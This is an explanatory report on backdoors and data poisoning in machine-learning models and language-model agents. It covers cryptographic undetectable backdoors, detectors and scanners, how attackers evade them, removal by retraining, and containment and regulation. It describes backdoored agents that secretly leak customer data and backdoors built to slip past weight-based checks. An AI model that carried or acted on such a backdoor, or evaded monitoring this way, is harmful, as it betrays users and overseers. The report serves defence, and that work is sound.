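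Goldwasser and colleagues' first method works when the bank can only send the model applications and read its answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The firm trains an honest model and adds a routine for checking signatures.
2. The routine treats the small details of each application as a possible signature of the rest.
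3. In an ordinary application the signature is invalid, so the honest model decides.
4. For a paying applicant, the firm computes a valid signature and writes it into the small details. The routine then reverses the decision.

The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If they exist, no feasible amount of testing will find even one application on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ. However, an expert who studied the model's weights might recognise the signature check.

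The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to some simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The firm uses the agreed data and algorithm, but it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The bank would have to solve lattice problems to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, and cryptographers believe those problems are infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and they left open whether such a backdoor could survive the training that adjusts every layer of an ordinary network.

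The loan example also simplifies the first method. A secure signature takes up hundreds of bits, far more than the last few digits of a loan amount can hold. With so few digits, a bank could try every possible ending. The method suits images or long documents better, because they contain many details that can be changed without anyone noticing.

#### What this means for poisoned data

These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only supply data, because the attacker alters the model in the first method and the random numbers in the second. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not produce a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the model's weights, because methods such as Spectral Signatures can find traces of poisoned records. They didn't prove this, and Spectral Signatures later failed in most of the tests against CatBack.

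In October 2026, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what poisoned labels can hide. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who plants a backdoor through labels has to teach the model this rule from a finite number of examples. If the finished model misses the trigger at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and fires by mistake at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, then its behaviour $h$ is itself a copy of the rule, with

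$$P[h(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule equally well, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that this defender could not learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy given 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted combination of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing.

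This limit does little to help a company that suspects nothing, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not. The result concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. A simple backdoor from poisoned data can therefore pass every ordinary test, even though the company could work out its rule after collecting enough triggered cases. The result also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key instead of relying on the labels.

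## Finding and removing a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor can search for it directly instead of waiting for accuracy to fall. A company that trained the model itself can examine the training data, and one that downloaded the model can examine the weights. A company that rents the model through an online service can usually examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

| What the company inspects | Access it needs | Sign of a backdoor | What can hide it |
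|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples, and sometimes a model trained on them | Duplicates, outliers, harmful content | Varied records with ordinary values |
| Inputs and outputs | The running system | Odd words, or answers that hardly vary | A trigger with no odd words |
| The model's response to a scan | The model file | Memorised poison, unusual attention | A trigger that isn't a phrase |
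| The weights | The model file and the model it was fine-tuned from | Unusual changes made by fine-tuning | Training designed to avoid those changes |

### Checking the training data

The simplest check is to look for duplicate records, because the easiest way to make a hundred poisoned records is to copy one. It would have found the exact copies in Kühlem and colleagues' insurance experiments but not the varied versions, which had less effect on the fraud models. This check can therefore make an attack harder even if it doesn't stop it.

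Near-duplicate examples can also reveal poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues made their poisoned web examples by copying genuine ones, adding a hidden element to the page and replacing the agent's action with one that leaks information. A developer who had both versions could search for nearly identical pages with different actions. The researchers did not test this, and an attacker could defeat it by leaving out the originals.

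Outlier checks look for examples that differ from others with the same label. Spectral Signatures does this with the vectors that a trained model computes internally. If $r_i$ is the vector for example $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average for its label, and $v$ is the direction in which the vectors vary most, each example gets the score

$$s_i = \left((r_i - \bar{r})^\top v\right)^2$$

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the trigger causes much of the variation, so that the poisoned examples lie far out along $v$. It fails if ordinary differences between customers cause more, which may be why the method did badly against CatBack's varied triggers.

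#### Guardrail models as filters

A developer can also have a guardrail model read each training example and flag harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues tried four such models on their agent traces. The table gives the share of poisoned examples each one caught, then the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged. "Direct" means traces the attacker edited, and "environment" means traces from a poisoned environment.

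| Guardrail model | Web, direct | Tool use, direct | Web, environment | Tool use, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

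No guardrail caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged 51.8% of the clean tool-use data, because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. At those rates, a developer with 4,000 clean and 100 poisoned traces would discard about 2,070 clean traces to remove at most 8 poisoned ones.

The best result came from AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples in the web data from the poisoned environment, with no false alarms. Those traces still contained the attacker's instructions, which a filter can recognise. But more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would have remained, and 225 had been enough for some direct attacks to succeed. In the tool-use data, 158 of 200 poisoned examples would have remained after the strictest filter, and 100 had been enough for a 97% attack success rate. The team inferred from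 these earlier results that the remaining examples were dangerous, but did not retrain an agent on the filtered data.

Guardrails did little better when they checked the finished agent's actions. In the web test with the poisoned environment, the attack success rate was 91.7% without a guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian. Sending a customer's details to another server can be legitimate in one task and a leak in another, so a guardrail that judges each action separately can't easily tell the difference.

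### Checking inputs and outputs

A company that can't examine a model or its data can still screen the text that passes through the model. ONION applies the word-deletion check for rare tokens to each input and removes suspicious words before the model processes the rest.

ONION works best on the rare words it was designed for. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model backdoors that made it answer rudely. ONION cut the attack success rate from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was a rare word, but only from 96.3% to 80.6% when the trigger was an ordinary sentence.

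ONION has no trigger word to remove when the trigger is the length of the input. In Wen and colleagues' test, ONION's most aggressive setting shortened inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, but the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The success rate fell slightly because some inputs had become too short to set off the backdoor. Deleting that many words could also damage honest users' messages.

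#### STRIP

STRIP tests whether an answer is suspiciously stable. It makes several copies of an input, adds a different piece of ordinary text to each, and measures the entropy of the first token in the model's answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. Adding text to an input normally makes a model less certain of its answer, but an input with a trigger phrase still produces the attacker's answer, so low entropy after the addition is a warning sign.

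Wen and colleagues tried STRIP on a news classifier whose backdoor activated at 90 tokens. They made 15 copies of each input and added about 60 tokens to each copy.

| Length of the original input | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45 to 54 tokens | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65 to 70 tokens | 0.79 | 0.01 |

STRIP exposed the backdoor only because the added text pushed the longer inputs past 90 tokens. It would probably miss a backdoor that activates at one exact length, since the added text would push inputs past that length. A company that uses STRIP to block individual messages would also block some that don't activate this backdoor, such as a 65-token message, because low entropy in these cases is evidence of a backdoor in the model rather than a trigger in the message.

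#### BAIT

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue it with high confidence once given the first token. BAIT therefore tries the tokens in the model's vocabulary as the first token, follows the most likely continuation of each, and has another language model judge whether the text is suspicious. BAIT needs token probabilities but not the weights, and a large vocabulary makes it slow.

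BAIT did not detect the length-triggered backdoors. It either found no meaningful target or produced an unrelated string. The backdoor's target was the name of a news category, which is too short to contain the kind of predictable sequence BAIT looks for. A backdoor that leaks documents would also be difficult to detect, because its output changes every time.

Wen and colleagues suggest that length triggers may be detectable, because a defender who knows about them can test the same request at different lengths. They recommend similar tests for other properties that aren't part of the wording, such as the layout of token positions. To detect a leak, a company can also check whether the output answers the question at all, a test that caught nearly all of RAGLeak's disguised documents.

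#### Monitoring an agent's actions

An agent leaves a longer record, or trace, than a chatbot because it calls tools and waits for results. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) trained detectors on 51 features of these traces, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the amount of data read. It used 1,198 traces from agents built on six commercial and open models, and half of the traces came from agents with a backdoor.

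Detectors trained on one model's traces were 92.7% accurate on that model's traces but 49.2% accurate on traces from the other five, no better than guessing. Timing was the main problem, since some models are slower than others. Training on traces from all six models, and adding the source model's identity as an input, raised accuracy to 90.6%.

However, Sanna compromised these agents by putting malicious examples in their context or replacing their tools with compromised ones, not by training a backdoor into them. The detector also learned from known attacks of the same kind. A trained backdoor that adds a single tool call to a normal task might change the record much less than these attacks did.

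### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft released *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), which describes a backdoor scanner for language models whose weights are available. The scanner is designed for a company that has only the model file and doesn't know the trigger or what the backdoor does. It runs the model but doesn't retrain it.

The method relies mainly on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. When the researchers gave such a model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, it often reproduced those examples, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family and the task.

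The researchers also found that a trigger changes the model's internal calculations. The trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only a little. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a plot of the attention weights. The entropy of the output also falls, most sharply when the backdoor always produces the same sentence.

Lyu found that attention from other words moved towards the trigger in a backdoored transformer, and Kim and Lee also measured high attention to a trigger word in their models. This pattern may not occur in every backdoored model.

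#### How a scan works

1. The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for randomness.
2. It looks for strings that recur in them, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes what the model writes.

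The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over the set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The first term is the attention the prompt gives to the candidate, the second is based on the output's entropy, and the third measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. A real trigger should make all three terms low.

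The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

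#### Results and limits

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner found 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five of these. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The next table compares detection rates for the hostile-sentence backdoor with those of BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

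| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan got these results even though the researchers gave it the exact hostile sentence.

When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or it did not rank in the top ten. In several cases the best candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, which the model had also memorised.

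These conditions favoured a method based on memorisation, because half of all the training examples were poisoned and every poisoned example contained the same phrase. An attacker who adds 100 examples to 4,000 gives the model far less opportunity to memorise them. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

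The last step of the scan looks for answers that become alike or code that becomes less secure. A backdoor that outputs the system prompt would need a different check, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say a defender could design. They also expect the scan to have difficulty with triggers that depend on context, and with attackers who train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. A trigger based on length has no phrase for the scan to recover.

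*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a harder trigger. The backdoor activated when a user wrote obsessively about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 short outputs sampled from the model related to the franchise, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step, but it suggests that sampling may reveal little about a trigger that depends on topic and tone.

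Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence. It says the method works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and can't be used on models available only through an online service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model, and notes that it doesn't inspect an agent's stored memory or surrounding software.

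### Reading the weights

It is hard to find a backdoor by running a suspect model if nobody knows the trigger. Khilar showed that a defender can sometimes read the trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model without running it. The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of that base model, which can be fine-tuned for a different task.

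Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference model in one part of the network. Let $x_k$ be the vector that represents token $k$ when it reaches that part, measured in the trusted base model. The score

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

measures how strongly the changed weights act on that token. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular word, the score for that word should be unusually high.

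The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with the average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for the same token in clean models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

For example, a token with a score of 5.0 is unremarkable if its average in clean models is 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, since $z$ is 0.4. A token with a score of 2.0 stands out if its average in clean models is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, since $z$ is 12.

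The highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors whose triggers were designed after the method was final. The models came from two families, and the larger vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The method produced false alarms when the clean models in the comparison had been trained differently. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. Rescaling the weight changes before the comparison removed both false alarms without losing any detections.

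Khilar also built two attacks against the method. In one, the attacker put the backdoor in the later layers of the network and changed the early layers only by adding harmless noise. In the other, the attacker included the method's own score in the training objective and penalised high values. The method failed to identify the trigger in both cases, and neither attack weakened the backdoor. Both attacks require control of the training process, so someone who only supplies poisoned data could not carry them out directly.

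It is unknown whether the method works on the models companies use. The tested models had at most about 500 million parameters, the task was artificial, and 12.5% of training examples contained the trigger. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only moderately better than chance at 7 billion.

#### Watch the Weights

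*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same kind of weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. The method extracts the 40 main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's weights. It then records the range of values that the model's internal signals take along each direction on ordinary inputs, and flags any later input that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

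In the study's own tests, this method caught 93% to 100% of triggered inputs across nine kinds of backdoor and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Methods that look for clusters in the internal signals need more examples of the trigger. In one of the study's demonstrations, such a method separated triggered prompts when it had 313 of them but not when it had 10.

The catch is in the ordinary inputs used for calibration. If the system monitors $t$ directions and has processed $n - 1$ inputs, the next ordinary input is the highest or lowest so far along any one direction with probability $2/n$. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

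$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 calibration inputs. Real rates are often much lower than this limit, which holds only if the calibration inputs come from the same source as the later ones.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector calibrated on data that didn't match their agents' tasks. For the tool-use agent, they used 1,000 examples, mostly general tool calls, and for the web agent, 10,000 traces from another collection. The detector caught every triggered input but also flagged 97% of ordinary airline tasks and 100% of ordinary web tasks, so its perfect detection rate means little. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the mismatch in the data, though the small calibration set may also have contributed in the tool-use test.

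### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Even a false-alarm rate below 1% can be too high if triggers are rare. Suppose an insurer's language model handles a million requests a year, 100 of which contain a trigger, and a detector catches every one of the 100. If $p$ is the share of requests with a trigger, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

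| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100 | 969,903 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the staff would have to read about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. At five minutes per request, this would take more than 800 hours a year. A detector like Sanna's, which is about 90% accurate when half the data are malicious, could raise close to 100,000 false alarms. After a few weeks of false alarms, the staff may well start to dismiss real ones.

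A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, it cuts 9,999 of them to about 100. Two detectors that both flag unusual wording would tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them would remove far fewer false alarms.

Alarms about a whole model are easier to handle because a company scans the model only once and can test any likely trigger the scanner identifies. If the model behaves normally when given that trigger, staff can dismiss the alarm, although the model may still contain a backdoor.

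### Removing a backdoor

Finding the trigger doesn't show which weights to change. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reached a similar result by splitting a model's internal signals into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the backdoor. The features that did control it were mostly in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer.

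Most removal methods therefore retrain the model. Kim and Lee compared several on the 7-billion-parameter model that answered rudely when triggered. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the 52,000 training examples, and the defender had 128 clean examples to repair the model. The table shows the attack success rate for four kinds of trigger.

| Treatment | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Rewritten style |
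|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 80.3% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| Replacing half the weights, then fine-tuning | 10.1% | 41.3% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| Defensive poisoning | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Training on clean data from the start | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |

#### Clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean examples is the easiest way to treat a backdoor, but its results are the least predictable. It almost eliminated the backdoor with the style trigger but hardly affected the other three. Larger clean datasets have also given mixed results. Backdoors stayed nearly intact in Boisvert and colleagues' agents but weakened sharply in Zhan and colleagues'.

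Replacing half the weights with those of a clean model worked better, but the company must have a clean model of the same design.

Developers can also train a model to resist inputs that provoke bad behaviour, but they may not find the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of training made backdoors harder to detect. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a variant that disturbs the model's internal signals instead of its inputs improved removal in the tested models, even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

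#### Defensive poisoning

In January 2026, Kim and Lee proposed that developers add harmless backdoors of their own. The developer picks four rare words as triggers, puts each into 1% of the training examples, and sets the answer in those examples to a string of random words. The model learns both the attacker's backdoor and the developer's, and partly merges them. In tests, the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour.

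The developer then trains the model to give normal answers when the harmless triggers are present. Let $x_d$ be a request with one of these triggers, $y$ the normal answer and $y_d$ the string of random words. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the same request without the trigger. In the second term, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives an answer, $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because the backdoors have partly merged, unlearning the developer's backdoor also weakens the attacker's. Huang and colleagues used the same principle on agents that already had a backdoor.

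The treatment reduced the success rate of every attack in the table to below 1%, but it can make the model less useful. A newer 8-billion-parameter model answered 77% to 81% of ordinary requests correctly after treatment, and 79% to 87% after fine-tuning on clean examples alone. A model that had never been poisoned answered 90% correctly.

The treatment's success also depends on the number of harmless triggers. On a smaller model, four triggers cut the success rate of all four attacks to 0.5% or less. With six, the attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time, possibly because the model had learned to react to anything unusual. The researchers could measure this because they knew the attacker's trigger. Without knowing the trigger, a company has no direct way to tell whether the treatment has worked or made things worse.

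#### Retraining from verified data

The most dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the poisoned data. The last row of the table shows the result a company could hope for, since the few remaining "successes" come from a model that never had a backdoor.

Retraining must start from weights that predate the poisoning, because the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' web agent survived retraining on fully cleaned data. An insurer can easily retrain a fraud model from scratch, but it can't do that with a language model that another firm pretrained on billions of pages, so it has to go back to an earlier version or choose a different model.

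Checking training labels against payment records would expose frauds marked as honest, but it would not expose the attack in which Pleiter and colleagues added a trigger to correctly labelled loans. To detect that attack, the company needs to know who supplied each record and whether anyone changed its fields afterwards. If it can trace the poisoned records to one broker or dataset, it can leave out everything from that source. Otherwise it may have to discard years of records, and the smaller training set could reduce the model's accuracy more than the backdoor did.

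## Limiting what a hidden backdoor can do, and who is responsible

No detector finds every backdoor, so a company has to plan for one that it never discovers. It can limit the harm by restricting what the model can read, whom it can contact and what it can decide without a person. Ordinary software has to enforce these restrictions, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

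| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions tied to the user | Leaks of documents and records that the user may not open | Leaks of anything the user may open |
| Less data in the context | Leaks of fields and files that the task doesn't need | Leaks of data that the task does need, and of training data |
| A list of permitted outbound connections | Tool calls to the attacker's server | Leaks in the reply or through a permitted service |
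| Confirmation before sensitive tool calls | Emails, uploads and payments that a person recognises as wrong | Calls that look normal, or that a busy person approves unread |
| Limits on automatic approvals | Large payments without review | Many small payments, and wrong refusals |
| A second model trained on independent data | Wrong scores that only one model gives | Leaks, and errors that both models make |

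### What the model can read and send

Permissions tied to the user would prevent the leak in the regional sales example, but they help less when an employee unknowingly triggers an agent's backdoor. The agent can then leak anything that employee is allowed to read, which is a lot if the employee is a director.

Giving the model less data reduces this remaining risk. If the lookup tool in Boisvert and colleagues' online shop had returned only the order's contents and status, the agent would have had no payment details to send. But the agent then couldn't complete tasks that need the missing fields.

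The guide by the NSA and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends classifying a system's output at the same level as its input. A summary of a confidential file then stays confidential, even if it looks harmless.

A list of permitted connections would block requests to the attacker's server in both the shop attack and Back-Reveal. It protects coding agents less well, because they often need to reach public sites where an attacker can also open an account. It does nothing when the attacker is the user and reads the leaked documents in the reply.

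Confirmation works only if the person sees the actual tool call, including its recipient and data, rather than the model's description of it. In the SilentCall tests, the backdoored models' output never mentioned the uploads. Too many requests can also make confirmation impractical. If an agent asks for approval 600 times a day and each request takes a minute to read, one person would need ten hours to review them.

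In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC warns that high-volume approvals may undermine human oversight. Reviewers may need enough expertise, information and time to judge an action, and the authority to stop it. To limit the number of approvals, a company could require human confirmation only for calls that move money or send data outside the company.

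### What the model can decide

A limit on automatic payments forces an attacker to make more claims, which increases the chance that a random audit will include one of them. Suppose the attacker wants a total of $A$, the insurer automatically pays claims of up to $c$, and it investigates a random share $r$ of those payments. The chance that it investigates none of the attacker's claims is

$$(1 - r)^{A/c}$$

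The table uses a target of €500,000 and an audit rate of 1%. The figures are invented.

| Limit per automatic payment | Fraudulent claims needed | Chance that none is investigated |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 10 | 90% |
| €5,000 | 100 | 37% |
| €1,000 | 500 | 0.7% |

An investigator could still mistake a triggered claim for an ordinary miss. But with the lowest limit, the audit would find about five claims with the same pattern, which would be harder to dismiss as ordinary misses. That limit would require staff to review every claim above €1,000. For premiums, the insurer could instead limit how far the model's price may differ from a simple reference price. This would cap the loss on each underpriced policy, but not the number of such policies.

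A second model can catch wrong scores below these limits. If the insurer pays a claim automatically only when both models clear it, the attacker's chance of success is no higher than the lower of the two models' rates:

$$P(\text{both clear}) \le \min(p_1, p_2)$$

In the invented fraud example from the first section, the backdoored model passed 98% of triggered frauds and the clean model passed 12%. If a claim had to pass both models, at most 12% of triggered frauds would get through. However, if each model flags 10% of honest claims, together they flag between 10% and 20%, so staff may have up to twice as many false alarms to investigate.

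The second model needs different training records, with outcomes checked by different people. A different algorithm trained on the same poisoned table could learn the same backdoor, as neural networks and boosted trees both did in the CatBack experiments. Even a clean second model may not be enough against CatBack, because the attack's altered records can mislead clean models too.

### Tracing and undoing poisoned data

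Provenance controls record where data came from and who changed it. The NSA guide recommends several that work together. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether the file has changed since the hash was calculated. A digital signature shows who approved a version. Everyone who changes the data signs the change, and an append-only ledger keeps the earlier entries. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the database.

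These controls expose changes made after someone signed the data. For example, a hash check would reject the new pictures that an attacker puts at an expired web address. But a false record can still have a valid signature, such as when a branch employee enters a false outcome and signs it. A signed model can likewise come from a dishonest publisher, which is what RAGLeak and several other attacks assume.

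Dividing permissions among employees makes false entries harder to create. One employee could enter the claim, another could record the result of the investigation, and neither could approve data for training. Two dishonest employees could still work together, but the insurer could use the signatures to identify which of their other records to check.

Pages collected from the open web have no signed original to compare them with. The guide suggests trusting an item only when it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site. However, Graf and colleagues simulated an attack that put the same comment on many unrelated pages, so repetition alone is weak evidence that a statement is true.

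To undo the damage, the company must know which version of the data each model was trained on, which model made each decision, and what input the model read. Suppose an insurer discovers that a broker has supplied poisoned records since March. It can train a new model on the February version of the data and run it on every claim decided since March. Staff then review the claims on which the two models disagree, starting with those that contain the trigger if the insurer knows it.

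Some decisions are irreversible. The insurer may not recover money paid to a fraudster, and nobody can recall a leaked document. The guide also acknowledges that a company may have to delete data it no longer needs, which conflicts with keeping every old record.

### From suspicion to notification

Suppose an employee finds that an AI customer-service agent has sent a record to an unknown address. The steps below for responding combine the measures in this section with the procedures that the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends for suspending agents, revoking their access, preserving logs and reversing their actions.

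1. **Stop the harm.** Revoke the agent's access, block the address and hand the work to people or another system. An earlier version of the model is a safe replacement only if it predates the poison.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the model, its training data and the complete logs before anyone retrains the model or deletes anything.
3. **Test the suspicion.** On an isolated copy with invented customer data, compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspected trigger.
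4. **Find the source and extent.** Trace the data to their supplier, identify other models that learned from them, and search the logs for similar actions.
5. **Repair the system.** Restore a version from before the poisoning, then review the affected decisions.
6. **Notify those affected.** Tell customers, regulators and the supplier what happened and what remains uncertain.

Notification often can't wait until the other steps are complete. A legal or contractual deadline may start when the company learns of the leak, while proving that a backdoor caused it could take weeks. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), advises banks to consider whether they could identify affected customers and reconstruct what the AI system did wrong. Banks have to set up the logs for this before an incident.

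The third step also matters legally. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a commentary on Nigerian businesses, distinguishes deliberate poisoning from poor data quality because the two require different investigations, legal analyses and remedies. A hundred wrong labels, for example, could come from either a fraudster or a badly trained clerk.

### What official texts require or advise

#### The EU AI Act

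Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, the measures must suit the risks and circumstances. Where appropriate, they must address data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

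Annex III of the Act lists many of the high-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, and selection of job applicants. It does not include fraud detection in vehicle insurance, customer-service chatbots or assistants that search company documents. Article 15 would therefore cover a backdoor in a health insurer's pricing model, but generally not one in the vehicle insurer's fraud model, nor most of the document leaks described earlier.

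These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and insurance, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on new data, which could introduce a backdoor, would count as such a change.

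The delay happened mainly because the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready. Without them, a company can't tell how much testing is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) also found legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The paper argues that legal terms and machine-learning research need to fit together better.

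#### Voluntary guidance

NIST describes its 2025 taxonomy as voluntary guidance on identifying and managing attacks. Its standard vocabulary can help a customer and a supplier write a precise contract. For example, a promise to test for "poisoning" might cover only a general loss of accuracy unless the contract names backdoors.

The NSA's May 2025 guide covers daily practice in more detail but is also only advice. Later research casts doubt on its recommendation to add clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Clean data did little to weaken the backdoors in the 250-document study and strengthened the one in the bird-name experiment. The guide also treats sudden changes in performance as a likely sign of an attack and gradual ones as a likely sign of drift. But a backdoor that affects one claim in 10,000 may cause no visible change.

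#### Rules for banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on April 17, covers how US banks should manage the risks of models in general. It replaced guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

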